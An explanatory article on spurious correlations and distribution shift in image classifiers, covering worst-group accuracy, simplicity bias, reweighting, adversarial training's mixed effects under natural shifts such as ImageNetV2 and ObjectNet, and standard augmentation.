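# Spurious Correlations and Natural Distribution Shift: When Debiasing and Data Augmentation Help

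## Distribution shifts, spurious features and how robustness is measured

A supervised machine-learning model learns to predict labels from labeled examples, such as photographs with species names or chest X-rays with diagnoses. Developers usually test the model on examples held back from the same collection. A good score on this test is a fair guide to how the model will do on similar data, but a poor guide to how it will do at another hospital, with another camera or on another population. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on.

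Accuracy often drops under a shift because the model relied on a feature that predicted the label in the training data but no longer does. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects many examples. Image classifiers that recognise cows on grass fail on a cow on a beach. A pneumonia classifier did well on scans from a number of hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and this helped predict the label because pneumonia was more common in some hospitals. Names for this problem include spurious correlation, shortcut learning and the Clever Hans effect (after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated signals). Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning,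 Clever Hans*, point out that the communities using these names pursue the same goal but mostly cite only their own work.

Two common remedies are debiasing, which changes how training treats spurious features, and data augmentation, which adds altered examples. Whether either helps depends a good deal on the kind of distribution shift.

### Kinds of shift

Write $x$ for an input and $y$ for its label. The training examples come from a joint distribution $P_{\text{train}}(x,y)$ and the examples in use from $P_{\text{test}}(x,y)$. Data from the training distribution are in-distribution, and data from a different one are out-of-distribution. Any joint distribution factorises in two ways:

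$$P(x,y) = P(y \mid x)\,P(x) = P(x \mid y)\,P(y)$$

The textbook types of shift, which *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) derives from this identity, differ in which factor changes.

- In covariate shift, $P(x)$ changes and $P(y \mid x)$ stays the same. A classifier trained on daytime photographs meets photographs taken at dusk, but a heron is still a heron.
- In label shift, also called prior probability shift, $P(y)$ changes and $P(x \mid y)$ stays the same. A disease becomes more common, while the scans of people who have it look as they did before.
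- In concept shift, $P(y \mid x)$ changes and $P(x)$ stays the same. Moderators tighten their rules, and a comment that used to count as acceptable now counts as toxic. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) notes that this can happen where classes depend on some frame of reference.

Concept shift is perhaps the hardest to adapt to, since $P(y \mid x)$ is exactly what the model tries to estimate.

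These types can be hard to apply in practice. Suppose birds start to appear on unfamiliar backgrounds. If $x$ is the whole image and the bird's shape determines the label, this is covariate shift, because the distribution of images has changed but the correct label for each image has not. For a model that uses only the background, the same change is concept shift, because water is now a much weaker predictor of "waterbird". *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) also observes that the usual definitions of concept shift fail when test inputs fall where the training distribution has no mass. A new scanner may well produce such inputs, and for them there is no old $P(y \mid x)$ to compare with.

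Applied work therefore often divides shifts by where the data came from. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets with real-world shifts, treat all the data as a mixture of domains. A domain $d$ might be one hospital, one camera or one region, with its own distribution $P_d$. Training and test data weight the domains differently:

$$P_{\text{train}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{train}} P_d, \qquad P_{\text{test}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{test}} P_d$$

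In a subpopulation shift, every test domain also occurs in the training data and only the proportions change. In a domain shift, the test domains are new, as when a developer trains a model on data from some hospitals and deploys it at another. Koh and colleagues use the term "domain generalisation" for the task of handling domain shifts. Some problems combine both kinds of shift. In their satellite-image dataset, a model must classify land use in images from later years than its training data, which is a domain shift. It must also do so in every region, although some regions supply far fewer training images, which is a subpopulation shift. Their example model reaches 55.3% accuracy on the Americas and 32.8% on Africa.

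However, a distribution shift does not always reduce performance. Koh and colleagues examined other datasets, from policing to product reviews, and left them out of WILDS because the shift caused no appreciable drop in performance. Results on WILDS therefore describe shifts that were chosen because they reduce performance.

*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four kinds of subpopulation shift. It describes each input by the features that define its label and by attributes that do not, such as background or a patient's sex. In a spurious correlation, an attribute is correlated with the label in training but not at test time. In attribute imbalance, an attribute is rare in training, and in attribute generalisation it is missing from training. In class imbalance, the labels are unevenly represented. Real datasets usually combine several of these shifts, and a method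 that deals with one may do nothing for another.

### Natural shifts and adversarial perturbations

A natural distribution shift arises from how people collect data: a new place, camera, hospital or population, with no one choosing inputs to fool the model. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that someone computes in order to make a given model err. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put this as an optimisation problem. Let $\theta$ be the model's parameters and $L$ its loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The attacker looks for

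$$\delta^{*} = \underset{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon}{\arg\max}\; L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

that is, the change $\delta$ that raises the loss most among all changes inside a norm ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around the image. The usual norm for images is $\ell_\infty$, which caps the change to any single pixel value at $\varepsilon$. Solving the problem exactly is NP-hard, as *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) notes, so attackers approximate. The standard method, projected gradient descent, computes how the loss responds to each pixel, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, pulls the result back inside the ball if it has left it, and repeats.

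An optimiser chooses an adversarial perturbation to be the worst one available, whereas a natural shift results from how the data were collected and need not be the worst case. The two also differ in size. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested models with $\ell_\infty$ budgets of 0.5/255 and 2/255, so each pixel value could change by at most two steps on a scale of 255. A new background replaces most of the pixels in an image, which is too large a change for any $\varepsilon$ of that order to cover. Finally, an adversarial perturbation depends on the model, through $\theta$ in the formula above, whereas a new hospital's scans are the same whichever model reads them.

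The distinction between natural and adversarial shifts is not always clear. Taori and colleagues count a shift as natural whenever the test images are unmodified. Their definition includes ImageNet-A, whose creators collected ordinary web photographs and kept only those that one particular network misclassified. Because a model's errors determined which photographs were kept, the set falls somewhere between natural and adversarial. Adversarial perturbations are also not always specific to one model, since a perturbation computed against one network often causes errors in others.

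Robustness to small worst-case changes and robustness to natural shifts are different properties by definition, so whether training for one improves the other has to be tested. Taori and colleagues test this using effective robustness, which is a model's accuracy under the shift beyond what its accuracy without the shift predicts.

### Core features, spurious features and artefacts

A core feature's relation to the label holds in every setting of interest. A spurious feature, or shortcut, predicts the label in the training data but not in all of those settings.

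Geirhos and colleagues show the difference with a toy experiment in which they trained a small fully connected network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers varied the positions, because it had learned location rather than shape. At least three rules, based on shape, location or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), would have fitted the training images equally well, so a test set with the same layout cannot show which one the network learned.

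The phrase "setting of interest" in both definitions above matters because whether a feature is spurious depends on the model's purpose. In *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021) imagine training images in which a bird's shape and a blue sky predict the label "bird" equally well. The same images could serve a task in which the label refers to the background, and nothing in them shows which task the developer intended. Similarly, a hospital marker that predicts pneumonia is a usable but fragile clue if the model stays in the hospitals it was trained on and their patients do not change, but it is spurious if the model is meant to work in any hospital.

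Some shortcuts reflect real patterns in the world, such as cows mostly standing on grass. Others, called dataset artefacts, exist only because of how people gathered or labelled the data. Delzer and Bender cite an image classifier that predicted "horse" from a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph. In crowdsourced sentence pairs, words such as "never" became a sign of contradiction. Better data collection can remove artefacts, but it won't remove real patterns, so a larger and more careful collection of cow photographs will still contain a lot of grass.

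### What average accuracy hides

Ordinary training is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Given $n$ training examples and a loss $\ell$, it picks the parameters with the lowest average loss:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}} = \underset{\theta}{\arg\min}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i))$$

Every example has equal weight, so a rare kind of example has little total weight. A dataset of 1,000 bird images, for instance, might be half waterbirds and half landbirds. In 950 of the images the background matches the label (waterbirds on water, landbirds on land), and in the other 50 it does not. One rule predicts the label from the background. Another uses the bird's shape and is right 90% of the time in every group, because some birds are hard to make out.

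| | Background rule | Shape rule |
|---|---|---|
| 950 images with matching background | 950 correct (100%) | 855 correct (90%) |
| 50 exceptions | 0 correct (0%) | 45 correct (90%) |
| Average over all 1,000 | 95% | 90% |
| Test set with balanced groups | 50% | 90% |

The background rule makes 50 errors and the shape rule 100, so ERM selects the background rule. Cross-entropy loss, which is more commonly used and also takes a model's confidence into account, favors the background rule too, at 0.20 against 0.33 if both rules are well calibrated. The background rule would also score higher on a held-out test set from the same source. But the shape rule does better when the four combinations of bird and background are equally common, with 90% accuracy against 50%.

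One might hope that a model using both features would do the sensible thing. On this training distribution, it would not. A waterbird's shape makes the odds 9 to 1 that the bird is a waterbird. A land background makes them 19 to 1 that it is not. Together that leaves odds of 9 to 19, or a 32% chance of a waterbird. The best possible combination of the two clues therefore goes with the background every time they conflict, and more images from the same source would not change this. Yang and colleagues give the general form, with $x_{\text{core}}$ for the core features and $a$ for the attributes:

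$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})} \cdot P(y)$$

The middle factor is the background's contribution. For a waterbird shape on land, this factor is about 0.36 in the training data, which lowers the probability of "waterbird" from 90% to 32%. With balanced groups, the factor is 1, so the bird's shape determines the prediction.

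The standard way to bring such failures into view is to score each group separately. A group here is the set of examples that share a label and a value of the spurious feature, such as waterbirds on land. Groups in which the spurious feature points to the wrong label are minority groups. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy of a model $f$ on whichever group it handles worst:

$$\text{WGA}(f) = \min_{g}\; P_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[f(x) = y\big]$$

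In the example, worst-group accuracy is 0% for the background rule and 90% for the shape rule. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), who built the widely used Waterbirds dataset on this same pattern, explain in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* why the minimum is the natural quantity. Accuracy on any mixture of the groups is a weighted average of the group accuracies, so it cannot fall below the smallest of them. Worst-group accuracy is therefore a lower bound on accuracy under every subpopulation shift among those groups. It guarantees nothing about a group that was never measured, such as birds photographed in a city.

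Measuring worst-group accuracy requires someone to know the spurious feature and label it. The smallest group may also contain very few examples. With 25 images in each minority group, a measured accuracy of 90% has a standard error of 6 percentage points. Model selection uses a score on validation data to choose hyperparameters and a stopping point, and Delzer and Bender found that scarce minority examples made this choice unreliable. Maximising worst-group accuracy can also be the wrong goal. If at least 900 of every 1,000 birds in use will stand on matching backgrounds, the background rule is at least as accurate on average as the shape rule. Preferring the shape rule then makes sense only if the exceptions matter in their own right or the share of matching backgrounds might fall.

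### Why networks learn the easy feature

In the bird example, the network relies on the background because it predicts the training labels better than the shape rule does. A shape rule that was always right would have a lower average loss than the background. Networks can still learn the shortcut in that case, because training favours features that are easy to use, a tendency called simplicity bias.

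*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) precisely defines a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of linear pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature alone. If all the positive examples lie above a threshold and all the negatives below it, one piece is enough. If positives and negatives alternate in seven bands along a line, the boundary needs six pieces.

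For their main image experiment, they stacked pairs of pictures. One class had a handwritten zero from the MNIST dataset above a photograph of a car from CIFAR-10, and the other had a handwritten one above a truck. Either half was enough to tell the classes apart, and even a network trained only on the photographs, the harder half, reached 95.4% accuracy. Four standard architectures trained on 50,000 of the stacked images all reached 100%. Replacing the photographs with random ones hardly changed these networks' outputs, but when the digits were randomised instead, the networks did no better than chance. Teney and colleagues later repeated the experiment with four pictures per image, and their standard models used only the digit, with or without popular forms of regularisation.

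Because the digit was a perfect predictor, relying on it did not reduce the networks' accuracy on the training distribution. Shah and colleagues therefore also built synthetic data in which the simple feature was only 95% predictive and each of the complex features was 100% predictive. Networks trained on the complex features alone reached 100% test accuracy. When the simple feature was added, they relied on it exclusively and reached only about 95% on test data from the training distribution, even after a search over learning rates and other settings.

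The mechanism seems to be roughly as follows. A simple feature rises and falls with the label, so the first steps of gradient descent increase its weight. A banded feature gives little signal at the start because its positive and negative regions largely cancel out. By the time the network could use the banded feature, the simple one has reduced the loss, leaving little to correct. Shah and colleagues prove a similar result for networks with one hidden layer: the weight on the simple feature ends up larger than the weight on the complex one by a factor that grows roughly with the square root of the number of input dimensions. Geirhos and colleagues add that the loss function, the architecture and the training data all affect which solution is easy to learn. A convolutional network, for instance, could not have used location to tell the stars from the moons.

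It is less certain how far this applies to real data. Glued digits and banded coordinates are artificial, and Morwani, Batra and colleagues say in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023) that researchers turned to such datasets because no general, rigorous definition of a feature was available. Shah and colleagues hypothesize that real spurious features are simple, which is plausible for grass and metal tokens. Even with balanced data and no obvious shortcut, a model can perform worse on one group because that group's examples are more complex for it, as *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports.

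### Debiasing and data augmentation

Debiasing means reweighting the training data, changing the loss or retraining the model to try to reduce its reliance on a spurious feature. In the bird example, a developer could count each of the 50 exceptions 19 times, so that they weigh as much as the other 950 images. The background rule's weighted error then rises from 5% to 50%, while the shape rule's stays at 10%.

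Data augmentation means training on altered or generated copies of examples. Most augmentation is generic, such as cropping, flipping or adding noise. Flipping a photo of a waterbird on water, for example, keeps the water background. Targeted augmentation randomises a known spurious feature and leaves the core features intact. For example, pasting each bird onto a random background would reduce the accuracy of predicting bird type from background to 50% on the training data too.

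Reweighting requires some exceptions in the training data and usually labels that identify them. If there are only a handful, a large network can memorise them and keep using the background to classify everything else. Pasting doesn't require any exceptions, but the developer has to know what the shortcut is and be able to cut it out without damaging the bird.

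## ImageNet classifiers: adversarial training under natural shifts

Adversarial training is the standard defence against adversarial perturbations, but in most tests it does not protect models against natural shifts such as new cameras and unfamiliar backgrounds. It can even make a network rely more on backgrounds. If it did protect against natural shifts, developers could prepare for them without knowing in advance what would change. Most of these tests used classifiers for ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

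### How adversarial training works

Adversarial training, in the form that Mądry and colleagues proposed, changes the ERM objective by replacing each image with its worst perturbed version:

$$\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{\|\delta_i\|_p \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i)$$

The training program alternates between the two halves of this formula:

1. It takes a batch of labelled images and the network's current weights.
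2. For each image, it runs an attack such as projected gradient descent against those weights, which gives a perturbation $\delta_i$ within the budget $\varepsilon$.
3. It computes the loss on the perturbed images with their original labels. The labels still apply because the changes are too small to alter what a person sees.
4. It updates the weights to reduce this loss and starts again with a new batch.

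The attack has to run again for every batch because the weights have changed since the last one. With seven attack steps per image, training takes roughly eight times as much computation as ERM. The method is a kind of data augmentation in which the model's current weaknesses determine how each image changes.

Adversarial training usually also lowers accuracy on ordinary images. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) reports that ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, reached 79.0% accuracy on a 100-class version of ImageNet without adversarial training, 79.3% with the smallest perturbation budget, and 69.9% with the largest. This loss matters under natural shifts too, because networks that do worse on ordinary images tend to do worse on shifted ones.

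### Effective and relative robustness

Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions. The models included 78 standard ones, 86 with a robustness intervention such as adversarial training or special augmentation, and 30 trained on much more data. The natural shifts included ImageNetV2, a new test set whose creators repeated the original collection procedure as closely as they could, and ObjectNet, which shows objects in a variety of scenes.

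In a plot of accuracy on the shifted test set against accuracy on the original one, standard models lie close to a line. The fit is almost perfect for ImageNetV2 ($r^2 = 1.00$) and good for ObjectNet (0.95). Researchers often call this pattern "accuracy on the line", after the title of a 2021 paper by Miller and colleagues. A newer architecture typically does better on both test sets, but no better on the shifted one than the line predicts from its original accuracy.

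To obtain the line, Taori and colleagues first transform both accuracies with the logit function, $\operatorname{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. They then fit a straight line to the standard models alone. Let $\text{acc}_1$ be accuracy on the original test set and $\text{acc}_2$ accuracy on the shifted one. The baseline $\beta(\text{acc}_1)$ is the shifted accuracy that the line predicts, and effective robustness is the distance above it:

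$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

A model can score well on this measure while being less accurate on both test sets, as long as it loses less on the shifted one than the line predicts. Taori and colleagues therefore add relative robustness, which compares a model $f'$ that had the intervention with the model $f$ from which it derives:

$$\tau(f') = \text{acc}_2(f') - \text{acc}_2(f)$$

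A useful intervention should make both numbers positive. Two ResNet-50s from the testbed show that, on ImageNetV2, one number can be positive when the other is not. One of the models was adversarially trained with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255.

| | ImageNet accuracy | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 76.13% | −0.77 points |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 62.42% | +0.53 points |

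On effective robustness, the adversarially trained network is ahead by 1.30 points. For relative robustness, adding each network's $\rho$ to its baseline gives its ImageNetV2 accuracy, so

$$\tau = [\beta(62.42) + 0.53] - [\beta(76.13) - 0.77] = 1.30 - [\beta(76.13) - \beta(62.42)]$$

The line rises by roughly 1.1 points of ImageNetV2 accuracy for each point of ImageNet accuracy. The 13.71-point gap between the two networks therefore corresponds to about 15 points on ImageNetV2, which puts $\tau$ at about −14. Even with a slope of exactly 1, $\tau$ would be −12.4. The adversarially trained network is slightly above the line, but the standard network is much more accurate on the ImageNetV2 photographs.

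The gain in effective robustness is also hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. Four ResNet-50s in the testbed with no robustness intervention have effective robustness between −0.77 and +0.31. Doubling the adversarial budget to 8/255 raises effective robustness to +1.35, but it lowers ImageNet accuracy to 47.91%, and relative robustness, calculated the same way, is below −25 points.

*The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020) cites work that found statistical biases in how ImageNetV2 was built, so some of the 11 to 14 points that models typically lose on it may come from those biases. This probably matters less for the comparison here, since both networks classify the same images and effective robustness measures them against other models.

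### Results on different natural shifts

Adversarial training did better on some of the other shifts, including one that uses neighbouring video frames. In that test, a model is marked wrong on a frame if it misclassifies that frame or any of up to 20 similar frames around it. Because the frames differ only slightly and the model is scored on the worst case, this shift is closer to an adversarial attack than a change of camera or place is. A third kind of shift, the ImageNet-R test set, requires models to recognise familiar objects in paintings, sculptures and other renditions.

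| Shift | Adversarially trained models | Effective robustness | Relative robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | One ResNet-50, budget 4/255 | +0.5 | about −12 to −14 (estimate) |
| Neighbouring video frames (ImageNet-Vid-Robust) | Average over ResNet-50 variants | +4.3 | −8.5 |
| Renditions (ImageNet-R) | One network with added denoising layers | +22.7 | +5.7 |

On the video frames, adversarially trained networks lost less accuracy than the line predicts, but the standard ResNet-50 was still more accurate on the worst frames. Across the non-standard models, accuracy under adversarial attack correlated strongly with effective robustness on the video frames ($r = 0.84$), but not on ImageNetV2 ($r = -0.05$).

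ImageNet-R is an exception, since the network in the table gained on both measures. Several similar networks also did well on a test set of sketches. Perhaps adversarial training discourages reliance on the fine texture of photographs, which paintings and sketches lack, but Taori and colleagues leave the reason open. The denoising layers may also have contributed.

Training on adversarial examples does not always reduce ordinary accuracy. With AdvProp, which trains on clean and adversarial images together, the large EfficientNet-B7 network reached 85.09% accuracy on ImageNet and an effective robustness of 0.66 on ImageNetV2, compared with 84.33% and 0.32 without it. Its accuracy on ImageNetV2 therefore rose by about one point, but the smaller EfficientNet-B1 and B2 did not improve.

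These models all date from 2020 or earlier, and the size of the effects in this older testbed may not carry over to current robust classifiers, which include newer architectures such as ConvNeXt and Swin. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) examined 21 adversarially trained ImageNet models, including ConvNeXt and Swin networks, but it studied whether they categorise images as people do rather than how accurate they are under natural shift.

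### Training on more data

Training on larger and more diverse datasets was the only intervention in the testbed that improved robustness to several natural shifts. The gains on ImageNetV2 were small. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, and several networks trained on a billion Instagram images had about 1.5 points. The most accurate model, EfficientNet-L2, used an additional 300 million images and lost 7.5 points, compared with the 8.6 predicted by the line.

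Some models trained on more data gained no effective robustness. For example, a ResNet-101 trained on the same 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.23. Taori and colleagues suggest that the diversity or quality of the labels may explain the difference.

They also trained networks on subsets of ImageNet, the smallest with one image in 32. Accuracy fell, but the networks stayed on the line. Reducing the number of classes did not change effective robustness either. More images from the same source made the networks more accurate but no more robust than their accuracy predicts, as the bird example would suggest. But the experiment only covers datasets smaller than ImageNet, and the testbed predates CLIP and similar vision-language models, whose much broader training data reopened the question.

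### Predictive but non-robust features

Adversarial training defends against perturbations but does little for natural shifts, partly because of what adversarial perturbations exploit. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that these perturbations exploit patterns that predict the label on both training and test images, but that a small change to the image can reverse.

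Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$, and let a feature $f(x)$ be any number computed from the image. In simplified form, the feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robust if it still does so after the worst permitted perturbation:

$$\text{useful: } \mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] > 0, \qquad \text{robust: } \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} y f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

A non-robust feature meets the first condition and fails the second. ERM can use such features like any others.

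In their best-known experiment, the researchers perturbed each training image until a standard network misclassified it, then relabelled the image with the network's wrong answer, so a picture of a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these images, whose labels looked wrong to any person, and it classified ordinary, correctly labelled test images far better than chance. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that also predict the label in unaltered photographs.

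A feature can be non-robust in this sense without being spurious. Suppose a faint texture in the plumage identifies a bird species in photographs from any location. The texture is a core feature, but changing the pixels by a few levels may be enough to erase it. A lake behind the bird is a spurious feature, but such a small change can't make it look like a forest. If the network recognises the lake by its large-scale appearance, adversarial training will penalise use of the texture but not of the lake, which could make the network rely more on the background.

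### Why adversarial training can increase reliance on spurious features

*Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) derives this effect in a linear model. The inputs $X$ are Gaussian with covariance $\Sigma$, and each coordinate is either a core or a spurious feature. The target is $Y = \langle X, \theta^{\text{opt}}\rangle + W$, where $W$ is noise with variance $\sigma_w^2$ and $\theta^{\text{opt}}$ gives weight only to the core features. The spurious features are correlated with the core features but add no information about $Y$ once the core features are known.

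An attacker with budget $\varepsilon$ can move the prediction $\langle x, \theta\rangle$ by at most $\varepsilon\|\theta\|_q$, where $q$ satisfies $\frac1p + \frac1q = 1$. The average loss under attack is then

$$L_{p,\varepsilon}(\theta) = c_2\,\sigma_\theta^2 + \big(c_1 \sigma_\theta + \varepsilon \|\theta\|_q\big)^2$$

with $c_1 = \sqrt{2/\pi}$ and $c_2 = 1 - c_1^2$. Here $\sigma_\theta^2 = (\theta-\theta^{\text{opt}})^\top\Sigma(\theta-\theta^{\text{opt}}) + \sigma_w^2$ is the ordinary mean squared error. With $\varepsilon = 0$ the formula reduces to that error, and $\theta^{\text{opt}}$ is the best choice. With a positive budget, large weights have a cost, and it may pay to accept a slightly worse fit in exchange for a smaller $\|\theta\|_q$.

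How this affects spurious features depends on the norm. Suppose that a spurious feature is almost an exact copy of a core feature in the training data. A model could put a weight of 1 on the core feature or a weight of ½ on each, and its predictions would hardly change. The attacker's reach per unit of budget would change as follows:

| Attack | What $\|\theta\|_q$ measures | All weight on the core feature | Half on each |
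|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ | Largest single weight | 1 | 0.5 |
| $\ell_2$ | Square root of the summed squares | 1 | 0.71 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | Sum of the absolute weights | 1 | 1 |

An $\ell_1$ or $\ell_2$ attacker has a total budget to divide among the features. A model that also uses the spurious feature is harder to attack, because the attacker has to spread that budget over more features. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker can move every feature by $\varepsilon$ at once, so spreading the model's weight across features doesn't make it harder to attack.

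Under $\ell_\infty$ training, the model shifts towards spurious features only when they are large relative to the core ones. If the spurious feature's values are three times as large as the core feature's, a weight of ⅓ on it gives the same predictions as a weight of 1 on the core feature, but an attacker can change the model's output by only a third as much.

Moayeri and colleagues checked this numerically with two core and three spurious features. Under $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ training, the share of squared weight on spurious features grew with the budget, but under $\ell_\infty$ training it grew only after they scaled those features up. They then simulated a distribution shift by disturbing the correlations. Models that could use all the features degraded more than models restricted to the core features, even when they had started with a lower loss.

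### Tests on trained networks

Core and spurious features can overlap in a photograph, unlike in a linear model that gives them separate coordinates. Moayeri and colleagues therefore also tested 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks. These were ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 models, with each architecture trained under $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms at five perturbation budgets per norm.

Two of their tests paste objects onto new backgrounds. The first uses ImageNet-9, which groups part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, and measures how much accuracy drops when the new background comes from a random class instead of another image of the same class. The drop was larger than for the standard networks in nine of the ten $\ell_2$ networks but only five of the ten $\ell_\infty$ networks. For a ResNet-50 with an $\ell_2$ budget of 5, the relative drop was 18.9%, compared with 9.7% for the standard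 ResNet-50.

The second test used Waterbirds. The researchers froze the networks to keep them adversarially robust and trained only a new final layer on the bird images. All of the $\ell_2$ networks and 60% of the $\ell_\infty$ networks had a larger accuracy gap between matching and mismatched backgrounds than the standard network of the same architecture.

Moayeri and colleagues also added noise separately to the important regions of an image and to the rest, and compared how much accuracy fell. Networks trained with larger $\ell_2$ budgets were relatively less sensitive to noise on the object and more sensitive to noise elsewhere. With $\ell_\infty$ training, this happened on RIVAL10, a dataset with ten broad classes, but not on a version of the full 1,000-class ImageNet. They suspect that backgrounds are a smaller-scale feature when there are 1,000 classes, because a smaller change can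 then make a background suggest the wrong class. That would match the condition in the linear model, but they did not measure the scale directly.

Moayeri and colleagues' evidence from natural photographs is weaker. They divided each network's accuracy on ObjectNet by its accuracy on ImageNet, and did the same for ImageNet-C, which adds blur, noise and similar corruptions to ImageNet images. The ratio stayed roughly constant for ImageNet-C, where backgrounds keep their usual relation to the objects. On ObjectNet, where that relation no longer holds, the ratio was lower for adversarially trained networks. They conclude that adversarial training reduces robustness specifically when a shift breaks spurious correlations.

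However, dividing shifted accuracy by standard accuracy does not fully control for the lower standard accuracy of these networks. On ImageNetV2, for example, ordinary models with lower accuracy also keep a smaller fraction of it under the shift, because the line relating the two accuracies has a slope above one and lies below y = x. Effective robustness corrects for this. In the larger testbed of Taori and colleagues, effective robustness on ObjectNet had a correlation of only about −0.2 with accuracy under attack. The tests with altered backgrounds are therefore better evidence for the effect than the ObjectNet result.

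In a final experiment, Moayeri and colleagues tested whether a shortcut can make a model harder to attack. They trained networks on small CIFAR-10 images with a faint red or green tint that was correlated with the class. The stronger the correlation, the more accurate the networks were under attack, provided that the test images kept the same correlation. This result counts against the broader claim that removing spurious correlations would also remove adversarial vulnerability. It does not refute the account of Ilyas and colleagues, since a tint may be quite different from the patterns that adversarial perturbations exploit.

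### When perturbations reduce reliance on a spurious feature

The mixed $\ell_\infty$ results suggest that the trade-off depends on the data. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) studies when the trade-off occurs, using a Gaussian model with two features. The core feature always agrees with the label, while the spurious one agrees with probability $\zeta$. Each feature forms two clusters, with means $+\mu$ and $-\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. A feature is easier to use when its separability, $m = \mu^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, is higher, meaning that its clusters are farther apart relative to their spread.

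Full adversarial training is hard to analyse because the perturbations change with the model at every step. Wang and colleagues instead train a linear classifier on clean data, use it once to perturb that data, and train a second classifier on the perturbed data. They then compare the two classifiers on clean test data in which the spurious feature is no longer correlated with the label.

The $\ell_2$ perturbations brought no consistent improvement. The $\ell_\infty$ perturbations made the second classifier more accurate over a broad range of separabilities when the bias was moderate. When the bias was severe, they still helped if the core feature was easier to separate than the spurious one, but the familiar trade-off appeared if the spurious feature was easier.

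A rough calculation makes these conditions plausible. If both features are one-dimensional with equal spread, the core feature's average signal for the correct label is $\mu_1$. The spurious feature's average signal is $(2\zeta - 1)\mu_2$, because the examples where it disagrees with the label cancel part of its effect. An $\ell_\infty$ perturbation reduces both signals by the same amount $\varepsilon$, so the weaker signal shrinks by a larger proportion.

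| | Core feature's pull | Spurious feature's pull | Share lost at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ (core, spurious) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate bias: $\zeta = 0.6$, $\mu_1 = \mu_2 = 1$ | 1 | 0.2 | 1%, 5% |
| Severe bias, easier spurious feature: $\zeta = 0.95$, $\mu_1 = 1$, $\mu_2 = 2$ | 1 | 1.8 | 1%, 0.6% |
| Severe bias, easier core feature: $\zeta = 0.95$, $\mu_1 = 2$, $\mu_2 = 1$ | 2 | 0.9 | 0.5%, 1.1% |

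In the first and third rows, the perturbation weakens the spurious feature more than the core one, which favors a second classifier that relies less on the spurious feature. An $\ell_2$ perturbation instead moves each feature in proportion to its weight in the first classifier, so a feature with little weight changes little.

Wang and colleagues confirmed the pattern with linear classifiers on synthetic two-dimensional data, using both the two-stage procedure and ordinary adversarial training, which recomputes the perturbations at every step. They did not test it on photographs, partly because separability is hard to measure or adjust in real data. This difficulty also means that a developer with a biased image dataset cannot yet use these conditions to predict whether $\ell_\infty$ training will help. The developer would have to measure accuracy on images that break the correlation.

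## Standard image augmentation: which shifts it helps with

General-purpose augmentation distorts training images at random, rather than choosing distortions to fool the model or target a known spurious feature. It makes ImageNet classifiers more accurate on blurry photographs and on paintings, but barely helps a shopfront classifier used on photographs from a new country. The benefit seems to depend largely on whether the distortions resemble the shift, and an operation that helps on one dataset can hurt on another.

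### What the augmentations do to an image

The simplest method adds Gaussian noise. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) added an independent random number to every pixel. The noise's standard deviation varied between training steps, up to 0.1 for the small CIFAR-10 images and 0.4 for ImageNet, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. Speckle noise instead multiplies each pixel by a random factor, so bright areas change more than dark ones.

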